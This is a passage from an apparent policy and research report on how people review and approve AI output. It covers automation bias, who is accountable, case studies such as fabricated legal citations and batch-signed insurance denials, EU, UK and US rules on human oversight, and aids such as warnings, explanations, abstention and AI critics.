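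Approvers who know what their audience wants can satisfy it without examining the evidence. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that anticipating what a third party prefers can make decisions worse. If a manager is proud of a new AI system, an approver can easily defend following its recommendation but needs courage to overrule it. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* points out that the process also favours approval if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written justification.

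Blame can also make an approver too quick to reject. Suppose a wrong letter costs an organisation £1,000 and rejecting a correct one wastes £20 of work. Rejecting a letter is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 2%. But an approver who is blamed for every error they let through, and hears nothing about needless rejections, has reason to reject any letter they doubt even slightly. This will raise both their catch rate and their false correction rate.

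### Answering for the outcome or for the process

An approver can answer for the outcome ("Was the diagnosis right?") or for the process ("What did you look at before you agreed with it?"). When an AI is right 99% of the time, a doctor who signs everything unread has an excellent record on outcomes. Asking about the process can reveal that the doctor didn't check, even when the diagnosis was right. It is also fairer to a doctor who checked carefully and missed something that nobody could reasonably have found.

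The evidence is mixed on whether it works better to hold people responsible for the process or for the outcome. *Check the box!* cites earlier research in which people performed better when responsible for the process but not when responsible for the outcome, and offers this as a possible reason for its own null result. Le and Kunz found something closer to the opposite. Their participants reviewed an AI-written letter that blamed a customer's power supply for a broken television, although a diagnostic report pointed to a possible manufacturing defect. Complacent participants were more willing than others to accept the wrong letter if the company would judge them on following its procedures, but not if it would judge them on results. However, judging participants on results did not by itself make them significantly less willing to accept the letter.

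The two findings may concern different things. People have to think about a decision to explain how they reached it, but they may need only a completed checklist to show that they followed a company's procedure. The plant operators in Bainbridge's account could fill in a log without noticing what the numbers were. An approver who has to say which page of the file supports the dose is answering for the process in the first, more demanding sense.

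### Blame for the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that naming a human can protect the system at that person's expense. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, Elish wrote, the human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. Public accounts focused much more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them with little practice for such a situation.

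The argument's first premise is that designers, managers and software share control of the result, leaving the operator with little. Its second is that people blame whoever was closest. *Judging one's own or another person's responsibility in interaction* (2022) supports the second premise: outside observers, such as managers, may overestimate a user's contribution and blame the user for a bad result even when the user was right to trust the system. However, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that observers did not punish decision-makers more for following an AI's advice than for following a human's.

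How much control an operator has depends on the job. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing simulated drones could choose one of the actions the system offered or reject them all. They rejected everything in only 6 to 22 of the 700 decisions in each condition. Rejection may rarely have been the best choice, but the figures show how far a system can steer a person by deciding what to offer. Pilots in an emergency have only seconds to act, but an approver who had time to open the sources and chose not to can fairly be blamed.

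### Oversight that excuses the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The policies still make a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt, because a human is supposed to catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can blame that human without anyone having to defend the decision to use the algorithm.

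The experiments on review support the first step, except that "unable" is too strong as a general rule. Reviewers miss many errors but seldom all of them. The word does fit a reviewer who lacks the knowledge or time to check. The second step is about how institutions behave and is harder to test. It holds only if an organisation would have hesitated to use the system without the promise of a human check.

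Under both Elish's and Green's arguments, someone can still be answerable if the human approver is removed. Someone chose the system, set the length of the queue and decided how many people would review it, and that person can be named too. Naming them matters because software can't lose a licence or explain itself to a bereaved family, and an organisation with no named approver may tell every complainant that the computer decided. Green proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

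Naming an approver is not enough to ensure that they check the material when somebody else controls their workload. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what accountable reviewers can examine. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who still have to decide every application after a promotion but get fewer hours for each one. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

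### Lawyers who signed without looking

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a federal court in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim, and ChatGPT invented court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing that cited them. According to the judge's sanctions opinion, LoDuca testified that he had read the filing for flow and large grammatical errors. He did not look up the cases. When the other side reported that it could not find them, the lawyers stood by them and later submitted ChatGPT's text as if it came from the decisions. The judge found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm.

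LoDuca had the legal knowledge to check and the authority to refuse to sign, and looking up a few cases does not take long. He lacked a motive to check because he trusted a colleague to have done the research properly. This resembles another of Le and Kunz's results, in which complacency reduced people's willingness to check only when their work was closely tied to that of a team. Schwartz, by contrast, lacked AI literacy, as he said he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. His firm's database also had limited coverage of federal decisions, but failing to find a case should still have worried him.

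Elish's argument fits this case poorly, since both lawyers could have prevented the error. LoDuca's signature let the court identify whom to question afterward, but it had not made him check beforehand, and the publicity did not stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had evidently not deterred enough people. The growing number of such cases doesn't show that sanctions have no effect, because many more lawyers now use AI, and courts never see the false citations that lawyers worried about sanctions catch before filing.

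### Doctors who signed in batches

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on how doctors at the health insurer Cigna rejected claims. A computer system compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for it, then passed mismatches to a doctor to deny. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in about ten seconds without opening the patients' files.

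Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine claims, applied only after patients had received treatment, and did not use AI. The case therefore shows that signing off can become a formality, but it does not measure how well doctors judge AI output.

The doctors had medical training but knew nothing about the patients, because they did not open the files. The procedure gave them no time to do so. They may have had formal authority to stop and read, but a doctor who did would have fallen far behind. They also had little motive to check, since they would rarely have to answer for a mistake. ProPublica found that Cigna had expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. If a doctor stood to lose £1,000 for each wrongful denial that a patient challenged, and one patient in 20 did so, the expected loss per wrongful denial would be £50.

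This is close to what Green describes, because a doctor's signature let an automated mismatch count as a medical decision. It is less like Elish's crumple zone, because the patients who went to court sued the company, and the signatures did not shield it.

### A report with invented references

In 2025, the Australian arm of the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report on the welfare compliance system to a government department, for about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. One reference credited a law professor he knew of with a book he had never heard of, on a subject that seemed outside her field. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a language model from OpenAI. It repaid part of the fee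 but maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood.

The firm probably did not lack the knowledge to catch the false book. Rudge spotted it at once because he knew the field, but anyone could have discovered that it did not exist by searching a library catalogue. The firm was also paid enough to cover the time for checking, and it had the authority to hold the report back. The remaining explanations are that its employees lacked a motive to check or that nobody was clearly assigned to do it. When a company puts its name on a report, the client knows whom to ask for a refund, but no particular employee becomes responsible for checking the footnotes. Each person who handled the report could assume that someone else had checked them.

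### When the parties dispute who decided

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether a human made the decision at all. On 13 July 2026, 26 current and former Meta employees sued the company in a federal court in California. According to a summary in Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), they allege that AI systems scored and ranked staff to select 8,000 of them for layoffs, and that people rubber-stamped the results. They also allege that the scores penalised employees whose activity had fallen while they were on medical or parental leave. Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions.

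These allegations don't establish what happened at Meta. Knowing who approved the layoffs would not settle the dispute either, because people approved them in both accounts. It would be more useful to know what those people could see besides the scores, how long they spent on each employee, and how often they departed from the ranking.

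## What laws require of the person who approves

In the Meta lawsuit, both sides agree that people approved the layoffs. Whether such an approval is enough depends on which law applies. Some rules specify what a reviewer must know, some require training or authority, and others require only that a person take a real part in the decision.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The Act's main rules on oversight cover high-risk systems, which include stand-alone software for hiring, education or credit assessment, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

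According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and halt the system. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

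Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. What counts as necessary presumably depends on the system. A hospital could hardly ask a receptionist to oversee software that reads mammograms, but it's unclear from the article whether any doctor could do it or only a radiologist. Support ought to include enough time, though neither article limits the length of an overseer's review queue.

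These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 26(2), according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

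Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires awareness of automation bias, which is a weaker demand than reducing it. A provider might think an on-screen warning is enough. But in Qazi and colleagues' trial, even doctors with AI training did worse with flawed advice, so a warning alone seems unlikely to protect anyone.

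Another problem is that the duty falls on the provider, who controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets, which affects how tired the reviewer is by the last one. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, because the competence and support that Article 26(2) requires make little sense unless they cover a risk that the Act names. They also argue that awareness measures have to work, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Both readings are plausible, but no court has ruled on either.

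Even on those readings, a breach would be hard to prove. A doctor who approves a wrong diagnosis may have deferred to the AI or made the same mistake independently, and an investigator couldn't tell which from one decision. The investigator would need many decisions, plus the right answers, and people may disagree about the right answer to questions such as whether a hiring process was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps would reveal a reviewer who spent one second on a file but would be little help in judging one who spent a minute, since time spent was a poor guide to accuracy in Beck and colleagues' study.

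The Act does not mention the opposite bias, excessive distrust of the system. A provider worried about liability could design its system to make reviewers doubt everything, which would raise both the catch rate and the false correction rate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to letting machines gradually take over decisions. That preference is defensible, but a patient or job applicant harmed by a false correction may not share it.

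### Two reviewers for one face

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name in a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. (EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if it considers the requirement disproportionate.)

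As an invented example, suppose each reviewer rejects 60% of false matches and wrongly rejects 1% of true ones. With one reviewer, 40% of false matches get through. If two reviewers must both confirm a match and they make mistakes independently, only 16% get through, but about 2% of true matches are rejected. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because two strangers who look alike will tend to fool both reviewers. The word "separately" matters because much of the benefit could disappear if the second reviewer sees that the first has already confirmed the match.

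Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that, under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. But the Act exempts certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review, and the provider decides whether its own product qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system can sway people whatever its maker intended. Article 14, which addresses automation bias, does not apply to exempt systems because it covers only those that count as high-risk.

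### Rules already in force for AI-written text

Two other parts of the AI Act already apply. One is the duty to promote AI literacy, which covers providers and deployers generally. The July amendment softened it. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that companies must now support their staff in developing AI literacy but need not guarantee a defined level of competence. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) adds that the duty extends to other people who operate AI systems on a company's behalf. A course on how chatbots invent sources would count towards the duty, which doesn't require reviewers to know anything about the drug, contract or accounts they are reviewing.

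The other is Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026 and comes closest to covering the approval of AI-written content. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must label it as AI-generated. It can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with "relevant knowledge and professional judgement pertaining to the subject matter". Reviewers must at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or approving a text without engaging with its substance doesn't qualify, nor does an automated check. Peter LoDuca, who read a court filing for flow and large grammatical errors, would not have met this standard, though the article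 doesn't cover filings like his.

By this standard, an office manager with no medical training can't review health advice for a clinic's website. The clinic may still publish the advice but must label it. The rule doesn't cover a reply to a single patient or a report that stays inside a company, because neither is published.

Under the guidelines, the exception also no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes to the text after an editor signs off. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a Florida case that shows why this matters. A lawyer told an appeal court that he had found and removed the invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, but the court had received the uncorrected version, so even a competent review would not have helped.

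Editorial responsibility doesn't require naming the individual who approved the content. Under the guidelines, the public should be able to easily find contact details for the responsible person, company or function, so an address for "the editorial board" would be enough. Readers would then know where to complain, but not who, if anyone, checked the facts.

### When a human decision counts as automated

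Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan is the usual example. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person consents. Otherwise it must involve a human in the decision, and people disagree about how much that human has to do.

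*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the European guidelines adopted in 2018, which require oversight to be meaningful and more than "a token gesture". The person must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If a company routinely applies computer-generated profiles without any real influence on the result, its decisions are still automated, even if a person signs them.

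The AEPD turns this into a fairly demanding set of questions. It asks whether the reviewer has the authority to change the result, and a prison officer who only passes on an algorithm's prediction of reoffending lacks that authority. It also asks whether the reviewer has the right training, and says that disputing an automated diagnosis requires a health professional in the relevant specialty. Finally, it asks whether the reviewer is independent. An employer that has just paid for a system may not welcome reviewers who overrule it, and limiting how many decisions they may dispute would also reduce their independence.

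The AEPD then asks about information and time. Before the decision takes effect, the reviewer needs to have the person's data and know the system's limits and what it left out. Overseeing decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day would mean reading 21 pages a minute, which the AEPD calls generally not feasible. Its questions are recommendations, so a company doesn't break the law simply by answering one badly, but they are the most concrete official account of a reviewer's working conditions in the rules discussed here.

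SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated credit scores, and lenders decided whom to lend to. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

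Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The court looked at the whole process of granting a loan, and a lender's formal power to say no was not enough to make the decision a human one.

Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that employees on a review team had been involved in the decisions. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown the employees' part to be much more than symbolic.

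These rulings leave it hard to tell in practice whether a reviewer is deferring. A loan officer who agrees with the score in 98 cases out of 100 may be deferring, or may have examined every file and found that the score is usually right. What the officer looked at is better evidence than the agreement rate. This is consistent with the 2018 guidelines, under which a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the recommendation and takes account of other factors. But this test still measures effort, so a reviewer could consult the whole file each time, reach the wrong conclusion, and still satisfy Article 22.

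In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the Article 22 change, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped it. The existing rules remain in force during negotiations, according to NautaDutilh.

### The UK allows more automation

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* shows that the only factor the new article requires people to consider is how far the decision relies on profiling. The article doesn't mention the reviewer's knowledge or time. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

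The larger change is to the rules for decisions in which no human was meaningfully involved. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards, in effect since 5 February 2026. Organisations must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records.

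For many decisions, British organisations therefore no longer need a human reviewer beforehand. Someone can review the decision afterwards if the person affected asks. This avoids many approvals that would only be a formality, but the check then depends on complaints, and few people may complain, as Cigna expected of its patients.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* summarises the regulator's position as requiring that a person be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Hopkins writes that, according to UK government guidance, the person also needs expertise and time.

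Practice seems to fall short of the law. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Some of these employers may believe that a recruiter makes the decision just by clicking "reject". The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

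### American rules on clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions. To qualify, the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends explaining in plain language what data the software uses and how it reaches a recommendation.

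This rule requires the product to let a clinician check its recommendation, but it doesn't require anyone to do the checking. If a nurse accepts every suggestion unread, the software is still exempt from regulation as a device, provided the maker designed and labelled it for independent review. The exemption covers only software that advises health professionals, not software that advises patients directly, but it has no general requirement that the professional specialise in the condition.

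Access to the basis for a recommendation also doesn't ensure that the reader can judge it. Steyvers and colleagues found this when they showed language models' explanations to mostly non-specialist readers. A clinician should do better in their own field, so the lack of a requirement that they have a relevant specialty matters more.

The law's exemption from FDA regulation does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the mammography and X-ray systems in the experiments described earlier would not qualify for it, however clear their explanations were.

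### Who may deny a patient's claim

American states have dealt more directly with the reviewer in laws about health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved" may make that judgment. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

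This is a requirement for domain competence in almost exactly the sense used in this report. It is narrower than requiring a medical licence, but it doesn't require the same specialty. A general internist could argue, perhaps correctly, that they are competent to evaluate a routine heart drug, but would have more trouble making that argument about a rare childhood cancer.

Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the company CureIS Healthcare, the law covers denials of both claims and prior authorization requests. Before an insurer denies either on grounds of medical necessity, a medical director must individually review the denial and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from another source. The medical director has this duty whatever the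 patient's illness, so the law requires the reviewer to have medical training, but not in the relevant specialty.

The difference could matter, because radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment rejected wrong advice somewhat more often than physicians from other fields. Those physicians could have met Arizona's requirement as far as medical training goes. But many radiologists accepted wrong advice too, so requiring a specialist would have reduced the errors without eliminating them.

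Both laws would make it hard to defend signing denials in batches, a practice a former Cigna doctor described. A doctor who signs a batch isn't reviewing cases "individually", and can't consider a patient's history without opening the file. But neither law sets a minimum review time, so an insurer could still allow two minutes for a file that takes ten to read.

Both provisions also require a physician's review only when the software would refuse a treatment. Software may approve a treatment without a physician, and they require no second look if it approves the wrong one. This is reasonable where the main danger is that an insurer will save money by refusing care that a patient needs, and it keeps the number of reviews down.

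### What the rules have in common

The table compares the rules on the reviewer's knowledge and power to refuse, and on proof that the reviewer catches errors. It also includes official guidance where it adds detail to a short legal text.

| Rule | Required knowledge | Power to refuse | Proof that reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | "Necessary" competence and training, undefined | Yes | Oversight must be effective, with no set measure |
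| AI Act, public-interest text | The subject of the text | Yes, for editors | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Competence to change the decision | Yes | None |
| UK, Article 22A | Not stated | Implied by "meaningful" | None |
| FDA exemption | A health profession | Implied | None |
| California SB 1120 | The specific clinical issues | Yes | None for reviewers |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medicine | Yes | None |

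California's law and the Commission's guidelines on public-interest text are the clearest about domain competence, but the consequences of lacking it differ greatly. A Californian insurer breaks the law if it lets an unqualified person deny treatment as medically unnecessary, while a European publisher without a qualified reviewer can add a label instead. The AEPD also recommends that a specialist review an automated diagnosis. Article 26(2) could be as strict as California's rule or much looser, depending on how regulators read "necessary".

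The AI literacy duty requires only support for training. The UK's text and the FDA's exemption require little more than a human presence, although the UK's text requires the person to be meaningfully involved and the FDA's exemption requires that the person be able to inspect the reasons behind the AI's output.

Many everyday approvals fall outside all of these rules. The care-home manager who signs the report recommending ibuprofen is not denying an insurance claim or publishing anything, and if the AI is an ordinary writing tool, it probably isn't a high-risk system. No rule in the table would stop the manager from approving the report alone, though other law would matter, including the general duty to take reasonable care.

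None of the rules clearly requires an organisation to show how many errors its reviewers catch. California requires insurers to review their AI tool's performance periodically, which could reveal how often the AI errs but not how many of those errors the doctors catch. Deployers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, but logs alone won't show how many errors reviewers catch either. Hopkins wants organisations that claim human review as a safeguard to show that their reviewers catch realistic failures under their actual working conditions. Green makes a similar demand.

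The EU may come nearest to requiring such evidence, through technical standards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) says that even defining effective oversight is a challenge. In August 2026 the German standards body DIN published a draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for that bias, overload, and the competence of people who review biometric matches. DIN's public consultation on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, so the final text may differ. Testing before sale could show whether an interface encourages deference, but only a hospital can measure how its own reviewers perform at the end of a long queue.

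## Aids and procedures that improve the check

To help reviewers catch more errors, an organisation can change what they see beside the AI's answer or what they must do before approving it. Either change may just make reviewers more suspicious of everything, which raises both the catch rate and the false correction rate. A good test of a remedy measures both rates and the time the remedy takes, but few tests measure all three.

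### A warning beside the answer

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* showed that doctors trained in AI still did worse when a model's advice was flawed. The same team then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In that trial, 72 physicians with AI training judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations.

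A control group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw a two-part cue. The first part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their general expectations. The second showed a rating of the particular recommendation, as a number and a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

Physicians given the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9), though the true benefit could be little more than one point. If the score weights all six cases equally and the cue helped only on the three flawed ones, the gain on those was about 15 points. Physicians received both parts of the cue together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because the benchmark score is the same for every case and doctors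 can't use it to decide which one to doubt.

Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which made the warnings unusually trustworthy. Any warning system becomes less believable as errors become rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that a cue turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half of 100 recommendations are wrong, it turns red 45 times, and 40 of those warnings are right. If only two are wrong, it turns red about 11 times, and fewer than two of those warnings are right. Doctors who find that about six in seven warnings are false alarms may well stop looking at them.

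### Explanations and sources

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether explanations help. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations could make people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues pointed out that people rely on an AI more when its answer is hard to check. An explanation could therefore reduce over-reliance by making the check easier.

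Some explanations help a reviewer check an answer more than others. "The maximum dose is in the table on page 4" points the reviewer to evidence that could prove the answer wrong, while "This is a standard dose for adults" only adds another claim to believe. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs, which are maps of linked facts, trusted wrong answers too much when they came with a helpful-looking diagram.

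Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support for checking an answer. They asked 162 members of the public to judge details, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and the third saw an AI-written explanation.

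The researchers published the share of answers that people accepted and the share they judged correctly. Together, these give approximate values for q and f, since

accepted = 0.3(1−q) + 0.7(1−f)

judged correctly = 0.3q + 0.7(1−f)

| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
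| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (q) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected (f) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

People with the AI explanation caught only about half as many wrong answers as people with the paragraphs, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. They also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, but they trusted the explanation no more than the other groups trusted their material. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would miss these differences and might choose the fastest aid.

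The choice of aid also depends on the false correction rates. By the formula f/(q+f), review with the full article reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 11% of the time. The threshold is about 16% with the paragraphs and 5% with the explanation. If reviewers' correction rates stayed the same for an AI that was wrong 7% of the time, only the explanation would reduce errors, because people who read it hardly ever rejected a correct answer. Those rates would probably change, though, since people check differently when errors are rare. If a missed error does far more harm than a needless rejection, the paragraphs could still be the best choice.

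The three aids led to similar accuracy when the answer was a simple fact, such as a location. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation and somewhat more accurate than people with the paragraphs, though the second difference could be due to chance. Software had chosen the paragraphs by matching words in the AI's answer, so they were more likely to cover what the answer mentioned than what it left out.

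Using the paragraphs instead of the full source would save a reviewer just over four minutes on a letter with 20 claims. A sensible design might show the matching passage first and keep the whole source one click away. Irons and colleagues did not test that combination, and professionals checking documents in their own field might use all three aids differently.

### Withholding some answers

An AI can also abstain, which means declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The answers it does give are then more reliable, and people handle the other cases themselves. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how abstention affects people's willingness to take the advice the AI still gives.

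Researchers analysed data from 455 people who made eight financial decisions online, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group received advice on every decision. The other group saw the message "No advice available" instead of advice on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

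Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% switched after experiencing gaps in the advice, compared with 38.2% of those who received advice every time. Among everyone else, the gaps lowered the rate from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the tasks less mentally demanding with the gaps. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that constant advice wears such people down, although they estimate that this explains only about two points of the 15-point increase.

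The experiment used only sound advice, so it measured acceptance and did not test whether people catch errors. A professional who accepts more advice after a few gaps might also accept more bad advice. People's opinion of their own skill predicted the response, but their actual accuracy did not.

Abstention also changes which outputs are worth reviewing. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors but introduces errors into 1% of the correct outputs. Review cuts the total from 50 errors to 39.5. If the AI instead abstains on 100 outputs, 30 of which it would have got wrong, the other 900 contain 20 errors, and the same reviewer would raise that number to 20.8. The organisation would do better to release the 900 without review and give the reviewer's time to the 100. It would need someone who can answer those 100 unaided, and an AI that can identify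 when to abstain.

### A second AI as critic

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, other models rated ChatGPT's recommendations, so the cue was a kind of critic. The physicians who used it could replace a doubtful diagnosis with a better one of their own. A critic might seem even more useful to a reviewer who lacks domain competence, such as the care-home manager with the ibuprofen report.

An AI critic helps the manager more when it identifies a specific problem than when it only gives a verdict. If it comments that the report never mentions heart failure, the manager can ask a pharmacist about the omission. A green light or the word "correct" only gives the manager another machine's judgment to defer to.

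Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty reports and 10% of sound ones, and 20 of 1,000 reports are faulty. It flags 114 reports, of which 16 are faulty. A manager who can't tell the true warnings from the false ones may reject all 114, which stops 16 faulty reports and blocks 98 sound ones. The organisation could get the same result without the manager by connecting the critic directly to the AI. If the manager instead sends the 114 to a pharmacist who is competent to judge them, the pharmacist could find up to 16 of the 20 faulty reports while reading only about a ninth of the total.

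The other four faulty reports may then be in more danger than before, like the unmarked cancers in the Nottingham mammography study.

Irons and colleagues' experiment shows how easily people defer to a critic. They told participants in the explanation group that "a different AI" would check each answer. In fact the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and the researchers had asked it to justify each answer. It still explained why some of the wrong answers were wrong, but people caught only about 41% of the errors. This was a hard test, since an honest critic would look for faults. But an organisation that asks one model to check its own work under another name may get similar results. Using models from different families, as Qazi and colleagues did, should help, though models trained on similar text can still share a misconception.

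A critic can also comment on a reviewer's work after the reviewer has reached a judgment. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference, tried this in 2025 with the researchers who review its submissions. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI emailed suggestions to reviewers after they had submitted their reviews. The AI pointed out vague or unprofessional comments and asked for specifics, such as which earlier studies a paper should have discussed. In a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, reviewers revised about a quarter, and the revised reviews were clearer and more informative. The trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors in the papers. But they could not simply adopt the AI's opinion of a paper, because it gave none and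 they had already written their own.

### Forming a view first

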